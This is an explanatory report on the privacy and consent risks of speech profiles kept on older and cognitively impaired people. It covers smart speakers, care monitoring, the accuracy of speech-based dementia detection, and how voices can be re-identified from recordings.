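# Speech Profiles of Older and Cognitively Impaired People: Privacy and Consent Risks

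## Speech profiles and the older adults they describe

A speech profile is a lasting, linked store of one person's voice recordings, their transcripts, and anything a company or researcher has computed from either. Older people acquire such profiles through smart speakers, companion devices, automated phone calls, audio monitors in home care, and medical studies. The profile is often a by-product of something else, such as setting a kitchen timer or letting a son check that his father got up that morning. But speech can carry early signs of dementia, so a store of ordinary requests can also serve as a health record. Someone who agreed to be recorded at 78 may be unable at 83 to understand what she agreed to, while her profile is still growing.

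### Recordings, transcripts and derived data

A recording keeps how a person spoke as well as what they said. *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely* (Saunders, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists pitch, jitter (small wobbles in the voice) and speaking rate among the features that speech data can contain in dementia work. The microphone also picks up coughs, the television and visitors. A transcript keeps very little of this. For example, "What day is it?" reads the same whether the speaker asked briskly or after a long hesitation. Saunders and colleagues point out that a recording may contain personal information that the speaker neither intended nor expected to disclose. Anyone who still has the audio can also analyse it years later with a method that did not exist when it was recorded.

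A transcript holds the words from a recording. It adds almost nothing to the audio, and software usually produces it, so one could class it as derived data. It deserves its own layer because text is small, cheap to store and easy to search. Anyone with access can find every mention of a fall or a bank in seconds, without listening. Transcription errors can also add words the speaker never said. A transcript can outlast the audio, too. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the company automatically deletes the audio of voice requests in the Amazon Shopping app but keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. When Alexa customers choose "Don't save", Amazon deletes their recordings at once but, according to its *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*, keeps each chat transcript until it has been inactive for 30 days.

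Derived data covers anything else that software computes from recordings or transcripts, such as a list of interests, a mood label, or a score for cognitive decline. It also includes the speaker embedding, which lawyers usually call a voiceprint. This is a list of numbers computed so that recordings of the same person produce similar lists. Derived data adds a judgement to the recordings and transcripts. For example, someone has to compare many recordings to find that a woman pauses more than she did in spring, but the finding fits in one cell of a spreadsheet.

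Deleting one layer of data does not reliably delete the others. Alexa's voice ID, the feature that recognises who is talking, depends on saved recordings, and Amazon warns that it may stop working if the customer deletes them. Deleting audio can therefore disable data derived from it, but a shopping transcript remains after its audio is deleted, so a customer would have to know the rule for each layer.

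*AI Caretaker* describes a voice system for people with dementia who spend long periods at home without supervision. A device in the home captures the patient's speech. A program on a remote server takes the transcript, looks up recent conversations, has a large language model write a supportive reply, and classifies anything clinically relevant. A database stores the conversations alongside records of medication, activity, emergencies and severity, which a caregiver reads on a web page. The patient only has to talk, with no button to press or form to fill in. This is the system's selling point, but it is also why a patient might forget that the system keeps records.

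Such material becomes a profile when it is kept and linked over time. An account or a voice ID links Monday's request to one from the previous winter. Asking for the date once means nothing, but asking four times every morning after years of never asking might be a sign of memory trouble. A memory test in a clinic ends when the patient goes home, but a store of recordings can keep growing. In 2019 Amazon told the US senator Chris Coons that it kept Alexa recordings and transcripts until the customer chose to delete them, according to TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes*. Customers can now have recordings deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months, but somebody has to choose the setting.

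Stored recordings can also be put to new uses. Amazon already uses recordings and transcripts to improve Alexa, as its *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy* explains to customers. Other uses may emerge long after the person has spoken. For example, an engineer who writes a better detector of cognitive decline in 2028 could run it on a weather request recorded in 2024.

### Who builds speech profiles in 2026

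A speech profile from a smart speaker consists mostly of short commands, with some overheard talk. An Amazon Echo constantly listens for its wake word but does not constantly record, as McClure explains in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* (2026). When the device detects the word, it streams audio to Amazon's servers. Sometimes it mistakes another sound for the word, which Amazon calls a "false wake", and that audio goes into the customer's voice history with the other recordings.

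Companion robots are designed for conversation, so they invite longer exchanges. In September 2026, hospitals and care homes in France were testing conversational robots and an AI-powered voice with people who have Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions, according to Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026). A systematic review, *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, supports using social robots in group activities, particularly reminiscence, in residential and day care. People reminiscing talk at length about their home towns, marriages and old employers, so a robot that kept its conversations would hold highly identifying transcripts. Some companions look like ordinary household objects. Amical is lending its screen-free AI companion phones free of charge to UK researchers who study people with dementia,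 as Dementia Researcher's *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research* (2026) announced in November, so the same phone can be used for companionship or research.

Automated check-in calls require only a telephone in the home. Black Enterprise's *'Checkwell Call' Is A Black-Owned Business That Uses AI To Address Challenges* (2026) describes a service that offers AI voice wellness checks for older people and peace of mind for the relatives who look after them. Another vendor, Kin-nect, collects the transcript, a brief written summary, the time and length of the call, and mood or wellness signals that its AI extracts from the conversation, according to its *Privacy Policy*. It also collects a "patient profile" in which the account holder enters health conditions, medications, mobility, interests, personality notes, and living situation. The policy treats the account holder and the person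 receiving the calls as different people, so Kin-nect may already hold a profile of the older person, written by someone else, before the first call.

Audio monitoring in home care intrudes most on private life because it relies on passive collection, which records speech during ordinary life rather than during a test or task the speaker knowingly performs. Sensi.AI sells such a system to home-care agencies, which place small listening devices in their clients' homes. The system operates in tens of thousands of homes, according to *Home Care Has Been Flying Blind for Decades* (2026) by Romi Gubes, the company's founder and chief executive. The software learns how each person usually moves, sleeps and communicates, then alerts the agency to departures from that baseline, such as unusual coughing, a call for help or confusion over medication.

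It is unclear how much conversation the company keeps. Gubes writes that the system neither processes nor stores the content of personal conversations, but the company advertises "relevant audio clips and transcripts" on its product page, *Unique Intelligence for the Care Network*. Sensi.AI's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) include a model notice to care workers that the devices may record nearby conversations "regardless of the conversation's nature". On the most charitable reading, the devices pick up everything and the company keeps only the clips that its software flags. Those clips can still include personal conversations, such as a client calling for help or arguing about her pills.

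The company's own numbers give this reading some support. Gubes says the model's data set contains over 1,000 years of audio from real homes. Monitoring ten thousand homes round the clock for one year would produce ten times that, so only a small share of what the devices picked up can have gone into it. The data set is still a very large archive of older people's home lives, and clinicians annotated thousands of hours of data to train the model. The *Terms and Conditions* also give Sensi.AI a perpetual licence to develop new products from aggregated, de-identified recordings and transcripts. Much of the surrounding text concerns a separate tool for sales calls, so it is unclear whether the licence covers audio from clients' homes.

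In research, the health purpose is explicit. The UK Dementia Research Institute's Minder platform underlies an NHS service in which household sensors send data to doctors and nurses, as Andrews describes in *Innovative home monitoring service aims to improve care for people with dementia*. Staff who support people with dementia in the institute's smart homes spend a lot of time phoning them about routine tasks, technical faults and alerts. Serban and Vaidyanathan (2026) set out a protocol for an automated conversational service that would take over some of this work. The researchers will also use the calls to develop algorithms that look for markers of cognitive decline in speech and language, with the aim of informing clinical decisions.

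The team first built a prototype in a test environment that simulated the smart-home alerts and staff dashboards. Reviews with clinical, operational and software staff began in December 2025, and recruitment and deployment began in late August 2026. Data collection will run for at least six months, until late February 2027 or later. Serban and Vaidyanathan hypothesize that participants will accept the system and that it will save staff time, but the deployment has not produced results yet. A participant may treat a call about a faulty sensor as only that, while the researchers may also use it as a speech sample. The researchers can explain both uses during recruitment, whereas people who buy smart speakers usually get less explanation.

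*Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia* sets out the protocol for a New York project using conversations that would have taken place anyway. Researchers analyse recorded talk between nurses and home-care patients aged 60 and over at VNS Health, one of the largest home health care systems in the United States, and combine it with nursing notes and standard assessments to look for early signs of impairment.

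### Dementia, mild cognitive impairment and capacity

Dementia is a decline in memory, language, reasoning or other mental abilities that is severe enough to interfere with everyday independence. Alzheimer's disease is the most common of its several causes. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact. It sometimes precedes dementia, but some people with MCI remain stable for years and others improve. Saunders and colleagues note that neurodegenerative disease affects speech long before the obvious symptoms of Alzheimer's appear. A speech profile that someone starts while healthy may therefore cover the whole course of an illness, including the years before anyone suspected it.

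At any given time, though, most older people have neither condition. Most also have capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises. Age alone is not evidence that someone lacks capacity, and in England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids inferring a lack of it merely from a person's age. A diagnosis doesn't prove a lack of capacity either. A woman with early dementia may be able to decide whether she wants a speaker in her kitchen but unable to follow the rules on how long Amazon keeps transcripts, which many healthy 40-year-olds would also struggle with. Treating all 78-year-olds as if they need protection would take away choices that are theirs to make.

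### Privacy as contextual integrity

People who need care tell nurses, relatives and paid carers intimate things all day, and mostly want to, so secrecy is a poor measure of their privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a better measure in 2004, called contextual integrity, under which privacy depends on whether information flows as the norms of its setting allow. Describing a flow means specifying who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence or in exchange for payment. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

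If a patient tells a visiting nurse that she forgot her tablets again, the nurse can tell the doctor without violating anyone's expectations. If the same sentence reaches an insurer, the disclosure breaks the norms of nursing, even though the patient spoke freely. With derived data, the kind of information also changes after it leaves the person. A woman who asks a smart speaker to add milk to a list has sent a shopping request. If software then estimates the state of her memory from how she asked, it produces a new kind of information that she never sent to anyone.

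This idea is hard to apply to a talking device in a kitchen because few settled norms exist for one. The home is a family setting, but it is also a medical one when the nurse calls and a commercial one when the device connects to Amazon. For new technology, Nissenbaum proposes comparing the new flow of information with the practice it disrupts and asking whether it serves the purposes of the setting at least as well. The UK Dementia Research Institute's calls would probably pass this test, provided participants understand them, because a possible sign of decline would be used for clinical care. It is much harder to say what purpose of the home a retailer would serve by keeping a record of the same sign.

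### A fictional user

Ruth, a fictional woman of 78, is the running example. At first she has no diagnosis and manages her own affairs. Her daughter buys a smart speaker, registers it to the daughter's own Amazon account and puts it in Ruth's kitchen for reminders, the radio and phone calls. Families often do this, and in October 2026 the UK consumer organisation Which? published advice for them, Crossland's *How carers can use Amazon Echo and other smart tech*. The speaker is still in the kitchen when a memory clinic later diagnoses Ruth with MCI and, later still, with dementia.

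Suppose Ruth gives the speaker 47 commands a week. Over 18 months, she produces about 3,700 recordings (47 × 78 weeks = 3,666), not counting false wakes. If each lasts three seconds, they add up to about three hours of speech, spread across every week of that period. If the daughter chooses automatic deletion after 18 months, the total levels off there, as each week's new recordings replace the oldest ones. The three-month setting would hold it at around 600. If nobody changes the settings, the total passes 12,000 in five years, and by then the recordings may well cover the months before and after the MCI diagnosis.

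The daughter accepted Amazon's terms when Ruth could still have considered them herself. The daughter also controls the recordings. She can follow Amazon's *Review Your Alexa Voice History* to open the Alexa app, filter the history by device and listen to what her mother said in the kitchen. Ruth has no login for the account, so she cannot open that history in the app or change how long Amazon keeps it.

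## What speech reveals about memory and health

Speaking requires memory, attention, planning and muscle control, so trouble with any of them can change how someone talks. Software can measure many of these changes, but it is much worse at detecting whether a particular person has a particular illness, especially from the short commands people give a smart speaker.

### From a recording to a score

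The software usually transcribes the recording, then takes measurements, called features, of its sound and wording. A statistical model trained on speech from people whose condition researchers already knew combines these features into a score.

Acoustic features describe the sound of speech. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) measured several of them in 83 older adults who read commands to Alexa. These included speech rate (syllables per second), pause ratio (the share of the recording that is silent) and shimmer (small variations in loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next). Compared with cognitively healthy speakers, those with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, with a lower pitch and more shimmer.

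Researchers usually associate cognitive decline with more pausing, but here the speakers with dementia were silent for a smaller share of the time. Cohn and colleagues suggest that the task may explain this, because speakers normally have to pause after "Alexa" and those with dementia may have paused less there. A model trained on picture descriptions could therefore incorrectly count their short pauses as a sign of health.

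Linguistic features describe the words a person uses. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping*, a review of detection methods for primary care, lists a narrower vocabulary, vaguer words, more pronouns and fillers, simpler sentences, repetition and weaker coherence as possible markers of decline. Some are easy to compute. For example, software can measure variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total, so "play the news, play the news" scores 3/6, or 0.5.

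Ashish and Turner (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures*, analysed a smartphone test in which people hear a short story and retell it immediately and again after a delay. Software converts the story and the retelling into lists of numbers and uses them to score how similar the two are in meaning, from 0 to 100. On the delayed retelling, people who reported a diagnosis of memory problems or dementia averaged 48, and everyone else averaged 63. The standard deviations were 19 and 15, so many people with a diagnosis scored higher than many without one.

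Some newer systems don't use hand-picked acoustic features. HuBERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of recorded speech, turns a recording into 768 numbers, none of which has a simple name such as "pitch". Those numbers also reflect who is speaking, so numbers computed to detect decline may also serve as a crude speaker embedding.

*Exploring neural correlates of automated speech-based cognitive markers through resting-state functional connectivity* describes a commercial telephone system in which an automated caller named Mili asks people to learn a list of 15 words, name animals for a minute, tell a story about a happy event and recall the word list. The call takes about 15 minutes. Software then transcribes it and extracts the speech features. From these it computes an overall score and separate scores for executive function, learning and memory, and processing speed, but someone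 who sees only these four scores can't tell whether the person had a cold.

### Comparing a speaker with their own past

From a single recording, software can only compare a speaker with other people, which is unfair to anyone who has always talked slowly. With repeated recordings, it can compare her with her own past speech. In an invented example, silence makes up 22% of the average older person's recordings, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If a speaker named Ruth is silent for 26% of a recording, she is well within the normal range. But if her monthly figure has averaged 18% for two years, with a standard deviation of 2 points, 26% is four standard deviations above her usual level.

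Clinics find this kind of comparison difficult. Formal memory tests take a long time and do not suit frequent retesting, according to *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*. *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German* notes that people also get better at the tests with practice. Everyday requests, such as asking for the weather, should not have this problem because people do not practise them.

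It is still unclear how much a healthy person's speech varies from week to week. Saunders and colleagues cite a study in which people without impairment recorded themselves on a tablet over several days, and their averaged acoustic features were fairly stable. But *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025), a review of 54 studies, concludes that researchers have not sufficiently studied how one person's speech varies, including with tiredness, mood and attention. New dentures or a greater distance from the microphone could also change the recorded speech. Repeated recordings make a change easier to detect, but someone still has to find the cause.

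### Cog-TiPRO and its 15 Alexa users

In *Cog-TiPRO*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of MCI in the commands people give Alexa at home. They followed 35 older adults for 18 months between 2022 and 2024, holding seven video sessions about three months apart. Fifteen of them also agreed to let the team collect their daily commands. Each gave about 47 commands a week, the same rate as Ruth.

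The team divided the 15 participants into two groups using the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short 30-point screening test. The eight who scored below 26 at the first session were classed as having MCI, and the seven who scored 26 or more were classed as healthy. These labels came from the test cut-off, not from a doctor's diagnosis.

For each participant and month, HuBERT summarised the audio, a large language model described any signs of decline in the transcripts, and a second program turned that description into 384 numbers. Another model then used the monthly results, in order, to classify the person as healthy or as having MCI. The team also had the language model improve its own instructions over three rounds, using the cases it had got wrong.

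Qi and colleagues trained the system on 14 people, tested it on the fifteenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone. Averaged over five runs, the best version was right 73.8% of the time, or for about 11 of the 15 people. Always guessing "MCI" would have been right for eight people, or 53%.

Fifteen people are too few to establish that the method works. A standard 95% confidence interval for 11 correct out of 15 runs from 48% to 89%, which includes the 53%. A method whose true accuracy was 53% would get at least 11 people right about one time in ten. Qi and colleagues also tried 34 combinations of models, and 73.8% was the best result. The 28 combinations they compared with their own method scored between 43% and 67%. Anyone who tries that many variants on the same 15 people can expect one or two to look good by luck.

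They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Accuracy fell to 64% without the audio, to 60% without the model of change over time, and to 47% without the improved instructions. The headline gain of 27 percentage points is measured against that last figure, which is worse than always guessing "MCI". Each person accounts for almost 7 points, so tracking people over time appears to have led to correct classifications for only about two more people.

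The study shows that this kind of monitoring is practical. People gave usable commands in their own homes for a year and a half, and the researchers could retrieve the recordings from Amazon. But a sample of 15 people is too small to establish how accurate the system would be for the public, particularly as all of them were already comfortable with mobile devices. The study also did not test whether the system could detect when someone starts to decline. The labels were based on scores from the first session, so the system was separating people whose scores were already low when they joined from those whose scores were normal.

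The signs that the language model picked out are strikingly ordinary. They include vague phrases such as "that thing", three or more identical requests within 30 seconds, asking again straight after getting an answer, and giving up on a correction with "never mind". Another is a day's log containing only alarms, lights and volume.

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A visiting grandchild can ask for the same song three times in half a minute. "Turn off the rock" counted as a sign of trouble finding words, but Alexa could have misheard "clock". Many healthy people use Alexa only to set alarms and control lights.

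### Repeated sessions, typed interviews and a larger corpus

*CogDrift-4D* (Vaish, Veeramalla and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, used the video sessions. Thirty-five older adults, apparently the same ones, answered questions, made their own requests and responded to Alexa's prompts in seven sessions of 40 to 75 minutes, spread over 18 months. The system analysed participants' faces as well as their voices and words. It classified 73.3% of cases correctly, though accuracy varied considerably between test groups (standard deviation 13 percentage points).

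Vaish and colleagues make a better case than *Cog-TiPRO* for the value of tracking people over time. A simple model that averaged all the sessions was 54% accurate, and one that treated each session separately was 55% accurate, both close to chance. An existing model designed for sequences of medical visits reached 66%, but with a spread of 13 points and only 35 people, the gap between it and the new system could easily be luck. A smart speaker without a camera would also lack the facial data.

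A participant's label can change during a study. Vaish and colleagues report the MoCA scores of seven participants, four of whom crossed the 26-point cutoff during the study. One went from 22 at the first session to 28 at the last, changing from "MCI" to "healthy" without any treatment that the researchers mention. Practice at the test may explain some of this. Whatever the reason, a system that disagrees with the label may sometimes be right.

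Conversation may reveal more than commands do. In *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*, Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot interview 153 Americans aged 55 and over about school, work, family and health. The participants typed their answers, so the study tests what a transcript can reveal without sound. The researchers tried to predict whether participants had said they believed they were experiencing cognitive decline, which is a looser criterion than mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

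The best of 18 language-model set-ups was right for 23 of the 31 people held back for testing, or 74%, with a confidence interval from 57% to 86%. Always guessing "no" would have been right for 20 of them. A model that used questionnaires, a short cognitive task and personality scores instead of the interview was right for 27. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the questionnaires, because some of their questions cover almost the same thing as the outcome. Still, asking people directly about their memory may work at least as well as analysing their conversation, and they would know that they were being asked about it.

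*PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence from 400 people across the United Kingdom: 200 healthy volunteers, 150 people with MCI and 50 with dementia. Clinicians diagnosed the patients without seeing any speech analysis. In one session with an on-screen agent, each participant named animals for a minute, named words beginning with P for another minute, and described a picture. The collection holds about 21 hours of speech, with transcripts made or checked by hand.

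The researchers trained their models on 320 of the participants and tested them on the other 80. They report F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. The best score was 0.85 for separating healthy people from everyone else, but only 0.59 for sorting people into healthy, MCI and dementia groups. In the three-group test, the system correctly labelled 16 of the 30 people with MCI, but labelled seven as healthy and seven as having dementia. It also labelled 10 of the 40 healthy people as having MCI or dementia.

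MCI is hard to recognise even in tasks that clinicians chose because they are demanding. Telling a smart speaker to "turn on the kitchen light" takes very little effort compared with naming animals for a minute, which requires searching one's memory. In Pahar and colleagues' tests, models that used hand-made transcripts did better than those that used acoustic features. But with *Cog-TiPRO*'s short commands, sound alone worked at least as well as almost every text-only model, perhaps because there were so few words to analyse.

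### How often a flag is right

A screening system's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Jafari and colleagues pooled the studies that reported these figures for mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and found 80% sensitivity and 77% specificity. Individual results varied widely. An American team detected 44% of its MCI cases, while a Cypriot team detected 89%.

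As an illustration, suppose a company screens 1,000 users, of whom 100 have MCI, and both sensitivity and specificity are 80%.

| | Has MCI | Does not have MCI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Although the system is "80% accurate", it flags 80 people correctly and 180 wrongly, so only 31% of the people it flags (80/260) have MCI. This happens because there are nine times as many people without the condition as with it, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. In a memory clinic where half the patients had MCI, 80% of the same system's flags would be correct.

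A flag still raises a user's chance of having MCI from 10% to 31%, and the absence of one lowers it to under 3%. A doctor could reasonably use that to decide whom to invite for a proper assessment, but it would be a mistake to write "MCI" in someone's record because of a flag alone.

Continuous monitoring makes false alarms even more common. If the company rescored everyone each month and errors were independent from month to month, 93% of users without MCI would receive at least one false flag within a year (1 − 0.8¹²). Errors about the same person tend to repeat, so the real figure would be lower, but still above the 20% from a single round. A company could reduce false alarms by requiring several flags in a row, but it would then miss some real cases or detect them later.

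Ashish and Turner studied 7,268 people in the remote part of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running American research project. Of these, 7.9% reported a diagnosis of memory problems, Alzheimer's disease or dementia. The full model combined the story test with questionnaires and demographic data. It flagged anyone whose estimated probability of having a diagnosis was above 6.6%, so a flag did not mean that the person probably had one. Among the 1,817 people held back for testing, the model flagged about 125 of the 143 with a diagnosis and about 425 of the 1,674 without one, so only 23% of the people it flagged had a diagnosis.

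Some of the 425 may have had an undiagnosed impairment, in which case the true figure is better than 23%. However, speech added little to what the questionnaires and demographic data could already predict. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen person with a diagnosis would score higher than a randomly chosen person without one, where 50% is guessing. Speech alone reached 75%, the questionnaires and demographic data reached 86%, and all three together reached 88%.

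People correctly flagged as having mild cognitive impairment (MCI) will not necessarily develop dementia. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* puts the yearly rate of progression from MCI to Alzheimer's disease at 3% to 15%, while *Survival analysis of spontaneous speech for predicting mild cognitive impairment-to-dementia conversion* gives 10% to 25%.

### Misheard words, accents and small training sets

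Speech recognition transcribes some speakers less accurately than others. The usual measure is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. When Cohn and colleagues ran Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on their Alexa commands, the rate averaged 0.12 for healthy speakers, 0.14 for those with MCI and 0.32 for those with dementia. The difference between healthy speakers and those with MCI was not statistically significant. All the speakers were reading from a script, so errors are probably more frequent in everyday speech.

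Errors in automatic transcripts can weaken a detector. When Pahar and colleagues replaced hand-made transcripts with automatic ones, their best F1 score for the picture description task fell from 0.85 to 0.72. When they combined all three tasks, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. Their recognisers had word error rates of roughly 40% and 60%, though part of that came from hesitations and speaker names in the human transcripts.

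Cohn and colleagues cite earlier work in which dementia detectors did better with faulty automatic transcripts than with perfect ones, presumably because the speech recognition software made more errors with people who had dementia. But such software also makes more errors with African American English, regional accents and people speaking a second language. A detector that treats transcription errors as a sign of dementia could therefore wrongly flag these speakers as having it.

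Small training sets add to the problem. Of the 54 studies in Jafari and colleagues' review, 25 had fewer than 30 people per group. With so few people and hundreds of possible features, a model can easily learn the quirks of its speakers instead of signs of decline, and then fail on new speakers.

In Taiwan, Saunders and colleagues observed that models trained on limited Mandarin data may produce a high rate of false positives in the wider population. They give no figures for that rate, but their explanation is plausible: a model trained on a few similar speakers would classify other ordinary ways of talking as abnormal. Tools for Taiwanese, and for Twi in Ghana, are even less developed. People in bilingual households also switch between languages in ways that cause errors in both the speech recogniser and the model. People with less schooling may do worse on a reading task for reasons unrelated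 to their memory.

Comparing a person's speech with her own earlier speech would remove some of this bias, since a lifelong accent is part of her baseline. It would not help if the recogniser consistently misrecognised her words, or if her profile included other people's speech. Pahar and colleagues deliberately kept helpers' voices in their recordings because real assessments include them, and Ruth's kitchen speaker would also pick up her daughter's voice.

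### Mood, Parkinson's disease and age

Speech can carry signs of depression and apathy, which Saunders and colleagues count as an advantage because both often accompany Alzheimer's disease. These signs can also cause errors in detecting cognitive decline, since a depressed person may speak slowly and say little without having dementia. Vaish and colleagues describe participants with MCI as showing more negative emotion, but their charts of emotions over time cover only one person with MCI and one healthy person, and the software judged emotion from faces. This is weak support for labeling a person's mood from a phone call, as Kin-nect's check-in service does.

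Personality is harder to infer from a person's words. Gautam and colleagues' best models, which used the typed interviews, explained about a fifth of the differences between people in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low) and in conscientiousness. That might interest an advertiser with a million customers, but the models would predict any one customer's personality poorly.

Parkinson's disease affects the muscles used in speech and often makes the voice quieter, hoarser and more monotonous. Some of these changes overlap with those that Cohn and colleagues found in dementia, so software may detect that a voice has changed without being able to identify the cause. The data sets offer little help with this. Pahar and colleagues' recruitment criteria covered several diseases, including Parkinson's disease dementia, but their labels distinguish only dementia, MCI and healthy. A high score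 for detecting dementia on such data is not evidence that a system can recognise Parkinson's disease from an everyday request, such as asking for the radio.

Speech also reveals a person's approximate age, which can make a detector look better than it is. In the Cypriot study from Jafari and colleagues' review, the people with MCI were 83 on average and the healthy ones were 74, so software that merely recognised older voices would have told the groups apart quite well. Pahar and colleagues avoided this problem because the average ages of their three groups were within three years of one another.

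### The case for early detection

Despite these weaknesses, speech analysis is worth pursuing because many people with cognitive impairment are undiagnosed. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* reports that about 40% of older people with dementia have no diagnosis, and only 8% of older Americans with MCI have a formal one. People diagnosed late or not at all lose time to arrange their care and finances while they can still decide for themselves. Their families carry more of the burden, often without knowing what is wrong.

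Timing now also matters for treatment. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan and China have approved antibody drugs that target amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. *Speech-based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials* explains that these drugs work best at the stage of MCI or mild dementia. A doctor still has to confirm the disease before prescribing them, but a cheap first test could help decide who should be examined.

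Speech is a good candidate for that first test because people can provide it from home, without a needle or scanner. Saunders and colleagues stress the benefit for people who live far from specialists, and for places such as Ghana, where strong cultural beliefs make some people unwilling to have blood tests. A system with many false alarms can still be good at ruling people out. Ashish and Turner's model is an example, as fewer than 2% of the people it did not flag had reported a diagnosis.

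These benefits all depend on someone telling the person the result and offering a proper assessment, as a research team or memory clinic can. If a company instead keeps a decline score in its database and uses it to help decide which products to advertise, the person loses just as much privacy but gets no medical benefit.

### Why a wrong inference is also a privacy harm

If a system infers from Ruth's request for the weather that she has MCI and passes that claim on, it breaks the norms under which she spoke, on Nissenbaum's view of privacy, whether or not the claim is true. A false score is then a privacy problem as well as an accuracy problem, even though it reveals no secret about her. European data protection law can cover an inferred health condition as well as a recorded one.

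People may also act on a wrong score just as they would on a right one. If the score wrongly indicates decline, Ruth's daughter might take over the bills, a home-care agency might recommend more hours, or an insurer might ask questions. People who expect decline may then read ordinary forgetfulness as confirmation. If the software misses a real impairment, Ruth may tell her family that her memory is getting worse and be told that her score is normal.

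A false score is also hard to disprove. Ruth may not know it exists, and if someone has deleted the recordings, she cannot check where it came from. To show it is wrong, she would probably have to take a memory test and share the result, disclosing more medical information to correct a score she never consented to.

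## How a voice identifies its speaker and how far disguising it helps

A decline score can only affect Ruth if someone connects it to her. Companies and researchers can remove her name and account number before they share a recording, but her voice stays in the file, and anyone who has another recording of her can compare the two. Software can also disguise her voice. In tests, this often protects a single short recording, but it protects much less when an attacker has several recordings of the same person, which is what a speech profile contains. Strong disguises also tend to remove the signs of illness that make the recordings useful to doctors.

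### How software matches two voices

For speaker matching, engineers first train a neural network to tell thousands of people apart by voice. After training, they ignore the network's guess at which training speaker is talking and keep the numbers from the layer just before it, which are called the speaker embedding. ECAPA-TDNN, a network used in most of the studies below, turns a recording into 192 of these numbers. The network can also produce embeddings for people whose voices were not in the training data.

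A program then measures how alike two embeddings are, usually by cosine similarity. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the size of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). The highest possible score is 1. For example, with only two numbers in each list, if a named recording of Ruth gives (3, 4) and an unnamed one gives (4, 3), their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. If a neighbour's recording gives (5, 0), its similarity to Ruth's named recording is (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 0.6.

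A threshold settles the matter. At 0.8, the program would accept the unnamed recording as Ruth's and reject the neighbour's. The attacker needs a named recording to start from, but a voicemail greeting or a video of a birthday speech might do. (The same clip could help a fraudster clone her voice, which is a separate danger.)

### Equal error rate and linkability

No threshold separates speakers perfectly. Suppose a tester has 200 pairs of recordings. Both recordings come from the same person in 100 pairs and from different people in the other 100.

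| Threshold | Same-person pairs missed | Different-person pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 1% |

The two kinds of error are equally common at 0.6, so this system's equal error rate (EER) is 6%. A low EER is good for the attacker. At 50% the system does no better than chance, so people who design disguises try to raise the EER towards that level.

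The EER describes a comparison between two recordings, so it is a poor guide to finding one speaker among many. With a false-match rate of 6%, comparing one recording with recordings of 10,000 strangers would produce about 600 wrong matches. Linkability, the probability that the right person scores higher than every other candidate, is a better measure for that kind of search.

Suppose an attacker compares an unnamed recording of Ruth with known speech from her and 20 other people. The recording scores 0.78 for similarity to Ruth's speech and at most 0.70 for anyone else's, so he picks Ruth. With 20,000 other candidates, somebody may well score 0.80, and he would pick that person instead. If he tests ten of Ruth's recordings against the original 21 people and identifies her in seven, her linkability for that group is 70%, compared with about 5% from guessing.

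### One recording among thousands of strangers

In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who collects named speech from the web and tries to match it to unnamed recordings that hospitals have shared with researchers. Both the named and unnamed recordings in the experiment came from VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube interviews with more than 7,000 celebrities. In each run, only five of the unnamed speakers also appeared among the named ones. The attacker did not know how many speakers overlapped, and used a strict matching threshold because avoiding false matches mattered more to him than finding every true one.

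At 100,000 comparisons, the system identified about two of the five, with 0.02 false matches for every true one, so about 98% of the matches it accepted were right (1/1.02). At 6 million comparisons (6,000 named speakers × 1,000 unnamed ones), there were 1.41 false matches for every true one, so only 41% were right (1/2.41). The number of true matches hardly changed, but false matches increased by about one for every 2.5 million comparisons.

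Wiepert and colleagues concluded that the practical risk of identifying a speaker appears small when the data sets are large. They may even have overstated the risk, because the network that computed the embeddings had already been trained on most of the same celebrity recordings.

That conclusion does not apply to Ruth's speaker. The experiment allowed the attacker only one recording per unnamed person and assumed that nothing linked a person's recordings to one another, whereas the recordings in a profile are linked by definition. The experiment also involved thousands of candidates, but someone who knows which house a recording came from may have only three voices to choose between, and a care home with 60 residents requires only 60 comparisons.

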